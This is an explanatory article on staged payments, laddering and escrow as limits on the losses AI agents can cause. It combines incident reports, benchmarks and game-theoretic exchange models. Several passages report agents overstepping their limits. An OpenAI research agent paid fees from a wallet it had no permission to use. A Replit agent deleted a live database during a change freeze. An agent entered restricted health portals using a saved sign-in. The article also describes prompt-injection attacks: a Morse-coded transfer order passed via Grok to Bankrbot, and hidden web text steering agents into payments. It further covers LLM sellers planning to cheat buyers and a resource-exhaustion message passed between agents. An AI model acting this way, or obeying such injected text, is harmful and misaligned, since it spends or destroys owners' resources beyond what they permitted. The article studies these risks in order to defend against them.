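# Staged resource commitment as a safeguard for AI agents that may be exploited

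## What staged commitment is and how agents are exploited

Staged commitment means releasing a resource in parts, with a chance to stop between them. Homeowners do this with builders, and wholesalers do it with new customers. AI agents are programs in which a language model decides which tools to call and then acts on the results. Staged commitment has become relevant to them because people now give them money, computing power and access to accounts, and some of the parties they meet try to cheat them.

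Suppose a company asks its agent to buy $10,000 of goods from an unknown supplier. If the agent pays the whole sum in advance and the supplier ships nothing, the company loses $10,000. The agent could instead pay $1,000, wait for a tenth of the goods, inspect them, and only then pay the next $1,000. If the supplier disappears after any of these payments, the company loses only that $1,000. However, paying in stages requires nine extra deliveries and inspections, and the supplier may not accept such small orders.

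The supplier is the *counterparty*, meaning the person, firm or agent on the other side of a deal. *Defection* means taking what the other side has handed over and not doing one's part. *Exposure* is the amount the buyer would lose if the counterparty defected at a given moment. The buyer pays $10,000 in total under both arrangements, but staging lowers the maximum exposure from $10,000 to $1,000.

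Staging takes several forms. Laddering raises the stakes or permissions in steps as evidence of good conduct accumulates. For example, a first order might be $100 and a fifth $3,000. A tranche is part of a budget that the payer releases after someone verifies a stated milestone. In escrow, a trusted third party holds a resource until the two sides meet agreed conditions. This stretches the definition a little, since the payer may hand over everything at once, but the counterparty still gets nothing before the check. A rate limit caps how much an agent may spend or do in a given period, whether or not anyone has checked the work.

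### Two commitments, not one

In the supplier example, the agent commits money to a counterparty, but its *owner* has already made a separate commitment by giving the agent that money. The owner is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whose resources it uses. The two commitments are easy to confuse because the same money passes through both. If the company loads $10,000 into the agent's wallet and tells it to pay in tenths, the company's exposure to the supplier is $1,000, but its exposure to the agent is still $10,000, because the agent could misread a number and send the full amount in a single transfer.

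Something similar happened in February 2026 to Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent built by the OpenAI employee Nik Pash that held a large stock of its own cryptocurrency token. A stranger on the social network X asked it for 4 SOL (about $320 in another cryptocurrency). The agent sent its entire holding, which OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) valued at $441,000. According to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000. So few people were buying the token that the recipient could reportedly sell them for only about $40,000, so the $441,000 figure greatly overstates the loss. There is also no evidence that the stranger tricked the agent, and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes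 that the transfer was reported as an error. The stranger asked for a small gift and broke no agreement. The owner had committed too much to the agent by letting it send the whole stock with one command.

An agent can commit resources wrongly even when no one is exploiting it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that was updating a crypto trading app in June 2026. When it could not get free tokens to test the app, it paid the fees from a funded wallet that it had no permission to use. No outsider had induced it to do this. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value.

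An agent can also fail its owner without making an unauthorised payment. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stays within its $5,000 budget but books a family holiday, with nonrefundable flights, for the wrong weekend. Every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, guards against this by asking a human to approve each purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to be dropped and thinks it should be, because an agent that needs approval every time is just a faster checkout button. If owners approve the instruction instead of each purchase, their exposure to the agent grows from one purchase to everything the instruction allows.

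The record so far suggests that this relation is a greater risk to owners than attackers are. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and found 72 that caused harm in the wild. Of these, 62 involved no attacker. The agent was carrying out its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as an amount in the wrong unit. These reports are a skewed sample, because a deleted database is more likely to make the news than an overcharge of a few cents, which may never be noticed.

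### Money, compute and permissions

The harm from a mistaken commitment depends on what the owner or agent handed over. Card payments come with dispute procedures, but many agent payments settle in cryptocurrency, where a completed transfer can't be reversed. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, cites an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in agent-to-agent transactions on a single platform, Virtuals, with no escrow or verification of the work, so the buyers had no point at which to stop.

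Compute can't be recovered once an agent has used it, so halting a runaway task saves only what hasn't yet been spent. Compute can also cost far more than the purchases that owners tend to watch. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small wallets to buy data for answering 76 financial research questions. Running the models accounted for between 58.4% and 99.9% of the total cost. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and about $2.20 on computation. The task budget capped only the data purchases, so it covered well under 1% of what Fable cost its client.

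The possible loss from granting a permission has no fixed limit. It depends on what the account or credential can reach, now or later, and the damage may come long after anyone remembers granting it. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of a customer, SaaStr, during a freeze on all changes. Wang and colleagues rebuilt that incident offline, with a test suite that shared its database with the live site. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. They also rebuilt a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent got into Australian government health portals. In 14 of 15 sessions across five models, the agent entered the restricted area with a sign-in saved in the browser. The owner of such a browser had made the commitment once, by saving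 the sign-in, and had probably stopped thinking about it.

### Dishonest and manipulative counterparties

Outsiders exploit agents in three main ways, the simplest of which is cheating them in a deal. Chen and colleagues tested this with 80 payment tasks in which agents paid in real cryptocurrency and simulated sellers sometimes overcharged, sent the wrong goods or billed twice. Nine of the 12 models fell for at least one trap. When a seller demanded a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. They were less likely to pay more than the published price, doing so in 60 of 343 encounters.

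Individual models varied widely around these averages. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. GPT-6 Astra was not exploited in any of its 127 encounters. Refusing sometimes cost more than paying again. In one task, Opus turned down a repeat charge of $0.001 and bought the same sheet elsewhere for $0.010. The rates are a poor guide to how agents would treat a $10,000 invoice, because the sums were tiny, each model ran each task only once, and the company behind the benchmark also operates the gateway through which it ran the models. But the results do show that several current models fail to check their own receipts.

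A counterparty can also exploit an agent through conversation. The most systematic early study of this is *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which had nine language models bargain with each other over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the right move was to walk away. Negotiations could last at most 30 rounds.

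Buyers exceeded their budgets in 0.36% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 11.76% with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price. Generous budgets caused a different problem. Sellers asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers told them despite an instruction not to unless necessary. The seller then named a price near that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and several of the weaker models accepted. Even when they didn't disclose their budgets, buyers with more money bargained less, and the gap between the best and worst average discounts across budget levels was nearly 9%.

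The models in that study are old now, and the stronger ones, such as o3 and GPT-4.1, never paid above retail. The finding about budgets is still relevant to staging because it suggests a reason other than theft to keep an agent's allowance close to the size of the purchase. Against a strong seller, weak buyers also paid up to 2% more than a strong buyer did, and weak sellers facing a strong buyer earned 9.5% less on average.

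Stronger models resist the standard pressure tactics. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) looked for unusual ones. They had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about a dozen bargaining ploys, some 30,000 in all. One buyer claimed that a "Geneva Coffee Convention" capped the price of beans, and another that the mathematics of its wallet kept it from paying more than $3. In the test market, a seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each, and a buyer with $30 valued them at $8 each, so any price between $4 and $8 left both better off.

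Without the ploys, GPT-5 stayed in that range in all 1,000 negotiations against itself. With them, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the small Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Even at a rate of 0.5%, an agent that makes hundreds of deals should expect to sell at a loss at some point, and the damage depends on how much is at stake in that deal.

What would agents do as sellers, if cheating paid? Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, and let them trade for ten rounds in each of five runs. Sellers chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise. Buyers learned the truth only after paying. The platform fixed the prices, which made the temptation easy to calculate:

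| What the seller does | Seller's margin per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$4 |
| Same, with an $8 stake and a successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

In one version of the market, ratings were the only check on sellers. In the other, sellers could also back a claim by putting a stake in escrow, $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the stake if the claim was false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, a seller who cheats on a staked claim earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly when *p* exceeds one quarter.

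With the stakes, counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625 and buyers' gains from $776 to $1,485, so honest trade more than replaced the profit lost from cheating. But buyers had so much money that every listed product sold, so bad ratings never prevented a sale and the ratings-only market did almost nothing to deter cheating. When sellers could talk to each other and were under financial pressure, counterfeits in the ratings-only market dropped below ten, for reasons that remain unclear. Under a simulated price war, the stakes made almost no difference (8.0 against 9.8).

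Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their intentions before they acted. In the ratings-only market, all of them planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating can no longer hurt. About 23% intended to build a good reputation on small sales and then exploit it on large ones. This is how an *adaptive adversary*, an attacker that changes its behaviour in response to the safeguard, would exploit laddering. The sellers cheated much less than their intentions suggested. Only about one sale in eight was counterfeit, even though cheating was always the most profitable choice.

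### Prompt injection

An attacker can exploit an agent without being a party to any deal. One method is *prompt injection*, which places text in content the agent reads so that the agent will follow the attacker's instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

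The best-documented loss, in May 2026, involved Grok, the chatbot on X, and Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a crypto wallet. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a digital membership pass, which raised Grok's permissions with Bankrbot, and then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on. The message was an order to transfer funds, and Bankrbot carried it out, sending three billion DRB tokens to the attacker. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) valued the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The final loss is unclear because, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the recipient reportedly sold the tokens and linked funds were later returned or converted. The attack is relevant to staging because an outsider widened the agent's permissions without any evidence of good conduct, and a single order was then enough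 to move the whole sum.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt both this theft and the Lobstar Wilde transfer. None of the five current models they tested repeated either one in the main runs, while the much older Llama-3.1-8B repeated both. There were so few runs that the current models' true failure rate could still be 10% or more. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports partly similar results from a small test of wallet agents. Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model both ignored a forged invoice and a fake investment pool, but both proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service for moving tokens between blockchains) that an attacker had planted in the documentation. A check outside the model blocked the deposit.

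In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, but only 2 of the 72 real-world incidents that did harm. The second figure may be low because attackers have not yet caught up with the number of agents that hold money.

### Resource exhaustion

In a *resource-exhaustion attack*, the attacker makes an agent waste compute or money, even if the agent finishes its task. The attacker need not receive anything, so safeguards that look for suspicious payments can miss these attacks. There is less evidence for this route than for the others. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier Microsoft experiment on a network of agents in which a single malicious message passed through more than 100 agents, used up more than 100 model calls and kept circulating for over twelve minutes. The models included GPT-5,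 so weak models don't explain the result. Each agent did a small amount of work that looked reasonable, and the waste was visible only in the total.

Agents can also produce this kind of waste without an attacker. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, some buyers went on haggling after the seller had stated a firm lowest price, and only the fixed 30-round limit stopped them. Qwen2.5-7B was especially prone to this when its budget was too low for any deal. A hostile seller could presumably cause the same behaviour deliberately by never quite saying no.

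## How dividing a commitment limits the loss

If the buyer of the $10,000 order paid in hundredths instead of tenths, its maximum loss would fall from $1,000 to $100. But it would have to inspect 100 deliveries, and with enough deliveries the inspections would cost more than the fraud they guard against. A short calculation shows roughly when that happens.

### Choosing the number of stages

Let *C* be the whole commitment and *n* the number of equal stages. Each check costs *k*, which covers the inspection and any fee for making a separate payment. With probability *p*, the counterparty is a cheat who keeps the first payment and delivers nothing. The buyer then loses one stage, *C*/*n*, and has paid for one check. If the counterparty is honest, the buyer loses nothing but pays for all *n* checks. The expected cost is therefore

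*p*(*C*/*n* + *k*) + (1 − *p*)*nk*

Adding stages shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is lowest when

*n* ≈ √(*pC* / ((1 − *p*)*k*))

For a $10,000 purchase with a 5% chance of cheating and checks at $2 each, this gives about 16 stages.

| Stages | Most the supplier can take | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $502 |
| 5 | $2,000 | $110 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $69 |
| 16 | $625 | $62 |
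| 50 | $200 | $105 |
| 100 | $100 | $195 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few divisions. Going from one payment to five saves $392, and going from five to sixteen saves only another $48. The buyer can only guess *p* for an unknown supplier, but a rough estimate is enough. If the true risk were 20%, the best choice would be 35 stages, at an expected cost of $114. A buyer that kept to 16 would expect to pay $151, still far less than the $2,002 for a single payment.

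The formula is for a cheat that disappears with the first payment, but if the stages are equal, the loss is about the same whenever the cheat leaves. A supplier that ships nine parcels as agreed and then keeps the tenth payment without shipping still takes one stage's worth, and the buyer has paid for more checks. Timing matters if the payments grow, because a cheat can wait for a large one.

Fees can rule out small stages. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a study of agents that trade over blockchains, cites the payment company Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments, which is 2.9% plus $0.30. Dividing a sum into several payments doesn't change the total percentage fee, but each extra payment adds another 30 cents. Under the formula, splitting a payment in two pays for itself only if *C* is more than 2(1 − *p*)*k*/*p*. With a 5% risk and a *k* of 30 cents, *C* must be more than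 $11.40, even if the inspection is free. An agent that buys data for a few cents at a time has nothing to gain from staging card payments.

Payment systems built for agents remove most of this cost. For example, x402 lets an agent pay automatically for each request to a service, using stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency). *Bajillion* (O'Grady and Policharla, 2026) describes a system for payments of a fraction of a cent. Its operator can fail to pass a payment on, but can't take more from a sender than the sender signed for. If an extra payment costs a tenth of a cent, splitting is worthwhile above about 4 cents.

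The rest of *k* is the cost of inspection, which for an agent often means running a model. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 used about $2.20 of computation per question, so $2 is a realistic price for a check that needs some reasoning. Comparing an invoice number with a list costs almost nothing. Stages also take time, which the formula leaves out unless the buyer adds the cost of delay to *k*. *XChange* (2020), a design for trading assets over a blockchain, lets traders divide each payment into *n* parts, but every extra part prolongs the trade, and the default is a single payment.

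### When a check misses the cheating

A supplier may send boxes of gravel, and an agent that reads only the delivery notice will release the next payment. If each check misses the cheating with probability *m*, the cheat gets the first payment for certain, the second with probability *m*, the third with probability *m*², and so on. The expected loss to a cheat is the sum:

(*C*/*n*)(1 + *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ⁿ⁻¹) = (*C*/*n*)(1 − *m*ⁿ)/(1 − *m*)

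With 16 stages of $625, a cheat takes $781 on average if the checks miss one time in five, $1,250 if they miss half the time, and $5,092 if they miss nine times in ten.

Double billing worked about 48% of the time in Chen and colleagues' tests, which gives a rough idea of *m* for one simple trick. At that rate, the expected loss is about $1,200, roughly twice what it would be with perfect checks.

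The formula also implies that, with enough stages, the better check is the one with the lower *k*/(1 − *m*), which is its price divided by its chance of catching the cheat. A $1 check that misses half the time is as good as a $2 check that never misses, if the buyer uses twice as many stages with it.

All of this assumes that misses are independent, so that an agent fooled at one check has a fresh chance of noticing at the next. That is doubtful when the same model runs every check. If the agent instead either sees through a trick every time or falls for it every time, the expected loss is *mC* + (1 − *m*)*C*/*n*. With *m* at one in five, the expected loss is $2,500 instead of $781.

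Chen and colleagues' results look more like this second case, since one model refused every repeat bill and another paid every one. An agent that always falls for the supplier's trick would pay all sixteen instalments and lose the full $10,000, and adding more stages would not help. The buyer would need a different kind of check, such as a second model or a small program that compares each invoice with the payment log.

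Checks can also reject honest work. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of good deliveries, about 15% of honest deals will fail at one of the sixteen stages.

### Value that arrives in one piece

So far, each part has been worth what the buyer paid for it, and the buyer could tell. Services that agents buy call by call come close to this. *A402* (2026) describes a payment system in which the client pays for a single run of a program, and the payment becomes final only when a valid result arrives. Special hardware verifies the run. No answer depends on a later call, so a client that stops after 50 calls has 50 answers it can use separately. The hardware doesn't check whether the answers are useful, so the client still has to.

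Suppose the $10,000 buys the parts of a machine, and an incomplete set would resell for only 60% of its price. The buyer makes its sixteenth payment, and the supplier keeps it without delivering the last part. The buyer has paid $10,000 and holds fifteen parts worth $5,625, so it has lost $4,375, seven times the $625 that the simple formula gives.

In the extreme case, the work has no value until it is finished. Martin and Schlag (2017), in *Finite Horizon Holdup and How to Cross the River*, use the example of a ferry passenger who can't swim and gets no value from being nine tenths of the way across. If the passenger pays during the crossing, then after *j* of *n* equal payments totalling *C*, *jC*/*n* is at risk until the boat lands. A company is in the same position if it commissions a program that won't run without its last module. Paying in stages protects the company only if it can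 verify at each stage that the work is real and that someone else could finish it.

Some goods can't be divided. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Ledger Swaps with Packetized Payments*, Dubovitskaya, Ackerer and Xu (2021) studied a method of swapping two cryptocurrencies in small alternating transfers. They note that it can't work for one-of-a-kind assets, such as a collectible token or the digital title to a physical object. The buyer could still pay in parts, but the asset would have to be transferred whole, so one side would have to go first.

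### Making it pay to stay

The stage-count formula treats *p* as fixed, as if each supplier were either honest or dishonest. But many suppliers will deliver or cheat depending on which pays better, and that depends partly on how the buyer divides the payments.

Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, build on this idea for software agents. Such an agent can vanish easily, and it may not be clear which country's law applies to it. They propose splitting an exchange so that at every point each side gains more by continuing than by leaving with what it has. Sandholm (1997), in *Unenforced E-commerce transactions*, recommends the method for parties who can't identify each other or can't go to court. He argues that where it works, it is better than enforcement because nobody has to pay for lawyers or intermediaries.

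*(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* (Sandholm and Wang, 2002) puts this method and several others into a common framework. An exchange is safe if, at every step, what a party would hold after leaving, minus the value of what it would forfeit by leaving, is no more than what it will hold at completion. A party might forfeit a deposit, an account in good standing or future orders.

Suppose the goods sell for $10,000 and cost the supplier $8,000, so it earns $2,000 if the deal goes through. Its cost of leaving is *d*. The supplier has already delivered a fraction *f* of the goods and the buyer has paid for them, which has earned the supplier *f* · $2,000. The buyer now prepays an amount *x* for the next part. If the supplier disappears, it ends up with *f* · $2,000 + *x* − *d*. That is no better than finishing as long as

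*x* ≤ (1 − *f*) · $2,000 + *d*

If *d* is $100, the buyer can safely prepay up to $2,100 at the start, $1,100 at the halfway point and $300 when a tenth of the goods remains. The safe amount falls because the supplier has less profit left to earn.

Sixteen equal payments of $625 break this rule. The first twelve are within the limit, but by the thirteenth the supplier has only $500 left to earn. Adding the $100 cost of leaving makes the limit $600, which is less than the $625 the supplier could take. Equal stages were best against a cheat who leaves at once, but they give an ordinary profit-seeker a reason to leave near the end.

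If the buyer always pays the largest safe amount, each payment is 80% of the one before and the deal takes 14 payments. But the first payment is $2,100, which is a lot to lose to a supplier that never meant to deliver. The buyer can instead pay $625 twelve times, then $600, and then a fifth less each time. No supplier can then take more than $625, and this supplier never gains by leaving. This schedule takes 21 payments, so the checks on an honest deal cost $42 instead of $32.

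The buyer has to guess the supplier's margin. If the goods cost the supplier $9,500, it would earn only $500, so even the first payment of $625 is too large. A supplier with a thin margin may be honest, but the buyer can rely less on its self-interest.

The two sides can also take turns bearing the risk. In the currency swaps that Dubovitskaya and colleagues studied, each transfer after the first matches the other side's last one and extends a new part on credit, so *N* parts take *N* + 1 transfers. If one side always went first, it would bear all the risk and the swap would take 2*N* transfers.

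Finding a safe order is harder when the goods differ. If each item's value doesn't depend on the others, a fast algorithm can find a safe order whenever one exists. If the items work together, as machine parts do, no algorithm is fast in every case.

Martin and Schlag object that when buyers can use a court or a dispute service but doing so is expensive, it can be better not to split the payment. A buyer who might sue over $10,000 probably won't sue over $625, so dividing the payment removes a threat that might have kept the supplier honest. This only partly contradicts Sandholm's preference for doing without enforcement, since he had in mind deals that no court could reach.

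### The last step

If the supplier loses nothing by leaving, the safe payments shrink from $2,000 to $1,600 to $1,280 and so on, and never add up to $10,000. If the buyer pays the remainder in a final payment, however small, the supplier does better to keep it and leave, because delivering the last part costs money and earns nothing more.

A buyer who expects to lose the last payment won't make it. The payment before it then becomes the last, and the supplier has the same reason to keep that one. The same applies to each earlier payment. By this reasoning, two parties who care only about money and know when the deal ends will never start.

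Rearranging the steps doesn't help. Whatever the order, someone has to hand over the final item, and if that item is worth anything to them, they are better off just before the handover than just after it. So with ordinary goods and no cost of leaving, two parties on their own can't meet Sandholm and Wang's condition. (A trusted third party changes this, which is the basis of escrow.)

A safe exchange is possible even if the cost of leaving is small, provided the goods can be divided finely enough. In the example, the last payment can be at most 1.25*d*, so the buyer needs at least 14 payments if *d* is $100 and at least 35 if *d* is $1. Sandholm and Wang also include a cost for each transfer, and if the exchange is divided too finely, these costs use up the gains from the trade.

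Computer scientists study a stricter version of the problem, in which they assume nothing about motives. An exchange is strictly fair only if each side gets what the other promised or neither gets anything useful, even when one of them breaks the rules. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, surveys this field. Two parties can't guarantee such fairness without a third, because one of them must send the last message that matters and can decide not to. Staging doesn't provide that guarantee, but it limits the unfairness to one stage.

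Dubovitskaya and colleagues analyzed a swap made in three transfers. Alice sends half of her asset, Bob pays the full price, and Alice sends the other half. The asset's price can change between transfers. Honest traders always continue, malicious ones care only about profit, and neither trader knows which kind the other is. A malicious Bob always stops after the first transfer, and a malicious Alice always stops after Bob has paid. If 90% of traders on each side are honest, 19% of the swaps fail.

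In their model, even with a stable price and an honest partner, Bob will continue only if he values completing the swap, in itself, more than the half of the asset he could keep by stopping. Small stages limit each victim's loss, but a malicious trader can still profit by running many swaps at once and keeping a small piece from each partner. *XChange* addresses this with a public record of who owes the next payment in every open trade. If everyone refuses to start a trade with a party that owes a payment, a cheat can defraud only once.

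Dubovitskaya and colleagues propose a deposit that a trader loses by leaving early, in effect creating a *d* where there was none. The deposit can be small because it only has to outweigh one step. For a $10,000 trade in sixteen parts, a little over $625 would be enough if the price were stable. A volatile price requires a larger deposit, which the parties should adjust as the price moves. Earlier proposals required collateral at least as large as the whole trade, so a trader could sell only about half of what it owned at a time.

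Another solution is to keep both sides from knowing which step is the last. *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) analyses a seller who invests in something that only the buyer can use, with no enforceable contract. If the seller had to invest everything first, the buyer would have no reason to pay, so the seller would invest nothing. Instead, the seller invests a little, the buyer repays it, and after each round there is some chance that the relationship ends for outside reasons. The buyer pays because more investment will probably follow. The instalments still have to shrink, because the buyer loses less by defaulting when less investment remains.

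In Pitchford and Snyder's numerical example, the ideal investment is 1 and the chance of a breakdown after each round is 10%. The first five instalments are about 0.20, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. Even if the relationship ends after the first instalment, the two sides get 70% of the greatest possible benefit, and after five they get 91%. Pitchford and Snyder see a similar pattern in public works contracts in which a government orders jobs one at a time and can stop after any of them.

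This method depends on the AI agent keeping secret how much it still intends to spend, because a supplier that knows this can tell which order is the last. Many of the buyers that Zhu and colleagues tested revealed their budgets. An owner could avoid the problem by not telling the agent its total budget.

Trading indefinitely has a similar effect. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of three agents with infinitely many items to exchange, who take turns as go-between for the other two. None of them has to trust the go-between's character, because a go-between that helped one partner cheat the other would spoil its own future trades. This does not help a company that wants a single delivery from a stranger.

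Martin and Schlag keep the known end but suppose that people ignore very small gains, perhaps because cheating takes thought or is embarrassing. If the last payment is small enough to ignore, nobody bothers to steal it, and the earlier payments become safe as well. The ferryman can then row nearly all the way, after which the passenger pays nearly all the fare and both complete a small final part. The passenger makes the large payment because being nearly across is worth nothing. The keys to a house work the same way, since handing them over takes the seller almost no effort and the house is useless to the buyer without them.

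This makes an honest deal possible, but the buyer can still lose nearly everything if the seller is malicious or goes bankrupt after the large payment. It is also unclear whether software ignores small gains, since cheating takes a program almost no effort and a few cents from each of a million deals adds up to tens of thousands of dollars. However, the sellers in Lei and colleagues' market cheated much less than they had planned to. Agents built on language models don't reliably follow the logic of the last step, at least not yet, but a buyer shouldn't count on that lasting.

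### Items that only the other side can use

The last step is a problem because the final item is worth something to the party who must give it up. Sandholm and Wang found that one-way items can help, and that the parties can sometimes create them. A one-way item is valuable to the receiver but worthless to the holder, so the holder gains nothing by keeping it.

In *Ripping Coins for a Fair Exchange*, Jakobsson explains the idea with a taxi driver hired to fetch goods for $100. The driver wants the money first, but the customer wants the goods first. If the customer pays $50 now and $50 later, the driver could leave with the first $50. The customer can instead tear a $100 bill in two, give the driver one half and promise the other on delivery. Half a bill buys nothing, so the driver has to come back, and the customer gains nothing by keeping the other half.

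Jakobsson's digital version replaces the tear with cryptography. The buyer first sends the shop an incomplete form of an electronic coin. The shop can verify that the coin is genuine, but the bank won't credit it. After delivery, the buyer sends the missing information and the shop can deposit the coin. If the buyer withholds that information, the shop sends the incomplete coin to the bank, which can then identify the buyer if they spend the same coin elsewhere. The buyer has therefore spent the money whether or not they complete the payment.

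Tearing the bill doesn't prevent loss. If the driver never returns, the customer loses $100, even though the driver doesn't gain it. If the buyer withholds the second half out of spite, the seller has delivered for nothing and can't prove what happened. Where such pranks are common, Jakobsson suggests that both sides tear bills, which makes a prank more expensive but still possible. Incentives also have no effect on an agent that crashes or misreads its instructions. A limit of $625 per stage caps the loss whatever causes the failure. A buyer that wants both kinds of protection can divide the payment and tear each part.

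Reputation can also serve as a one-way item. The parties lock a trader's record of good conduct at the start of a deal, and the other side unlocks it on completion. A trader that leaves early has to continue without its record, while the other side loses nothing by unlocking it because it can't use someone else's record. This works only for traders with a record worth keeping. Dubovitskaya and colleagues note that one trader can create many accounts on an open blockchain. A cheat that uses a new account for every deal has no record to lock.

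## Raising the stakes with a counterparty step by step

Laddering suits a buyer that expects to deal with a supplier many times, because the small early orders serve as tests that may expose a cheat.

Within a single $10,000 purchase, the safe prepayments shrink towards the end because the supplier has less profit left to lose by leaving. In a series of orders with no known last one, the profit at stake doesn't shrink this way. Suppose a supplier earns 20% on each order and values the next order at 95% of the current one because it may never come. If the orders stay the same size, delivering every time is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.95), or four times the value of one order. Stealing a prepayment is worth one order. This ratio is the same for orders of $100 and $10,000, and the prospect of larger orders raises it. The stakes can therefore grow from order to order, even if the payments within each order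 shrink.

### Why partners start small

*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) presents the standard model of raising stakes gradually. Two partners jointly set the stakes of their relationship over time, and each separately decides whether to cooperate or betray. Neither knows whether the other is trustworthy. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither partner would gain by abandoning. In the best equilibria, the partners generally start small and let the stakes grow. Untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, and two trustworthy partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

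An agent buying from a stranger has a simpler problem, because it is mainly the supplier who can cheat. *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses a one-sided version in which one party sets the project's size each period and the other has one of a continuous range of types. A small numerical example shows why cheats leave early.

The first order is $100, and later orders grow to at most $10,000. A supplier that delivers earns 20% of the payment. A dishonest supplier runs several frauds at once and expects a 40% chance that someone's complaint will close its account before the next order, so it values that order at 60% of its size. With each order, it can steal the payment or deliver, earn its 20%, and steal the next payment. The table compares these two choices when orders grow slowly and when they grow quickly.

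| Order | Steal now, 25% growth | Wait, 25% growth | Steal now, doubling | Wait, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $95 | $100 | $140 |
| 2 | $125 | $119 | $200 | $280 |
| 4 | $195 | $186 | $800 | $1,120 |
| 7 | $381 | $362 | $6,400 | $7,280 |
| 8 | $477 | $453 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

On the slow ladder the cheat steals the first $100. On the fast one it behaves well for seven orders and steals $10,000 on the eighth. In general, if *m* is the profit margin, *δ* the weight on the next order and *r* the ratio of each order to the one before, waiting pays when

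*m* + *δr* > 1, or *r* > (1 − *m*)/*δ*

The threshold here is 0.8/0.6, so a cheat gains by waiting if each order is more than a third larger than the last. If complaints close 40% of the accounts between orders, only 2.8% of cheats reach the eighth order on the fast ladder, and the average theft per cheat is $280. If the cheats are just impatient, they all reach the eighth order.

The buyer also has to stick to the schedule, even though a supplier that delivers the first $100 order on the slow ladder has shown that it isn't this kind of cheat, and the remaining small orders seem unnecessary. If the buyer skips them and jumps to $10,000, a cheat that expects the jump will deliver the first order too, because waiting is now worth $6,020. Watson finds that honest and dishonest partners do not separate as quickly under a strong requirement that the plan survive renegotiation. An owner can take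 the decision away from the agent by fixing the schedule in advance, which also helps against a supplier that is good at asking for exceptions.

Trade can be worthwhile even for a buyer who expects almost every supplier to cheat, if the first order is small enough. Suppose the buyer gains 10% on every order, discounts by 1% from one order to the next, and believes 999 suppliers in 1,000 are cheats of the kind in the table. Reaching full-size orders with an honest supplier is then worth $100,000 at the time it happens. A 25% ladder that starts at $100 has an expected loss of $100 and an expected gain of about $85, so it isn't worth trying. Starting at $50 adds three orders to the climb, but the expected loss falls to $50 and the expected gain only to $82, so that ladder is worth trying.

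Each extra step at the start cuts the first stake by a fifth but delays full trade by only one order, which costs about 1%. So unless the buyer is certain that the counterparty will cheat, some first stake is small enough to be worth risking. This version of the argument works only if cheats are less patient than the buyer. If they were equally patient, stakes would have to grow so slowly to keep them from waiting for a larger stake before cheating that the delay would cancel the benefit of starting smaller.

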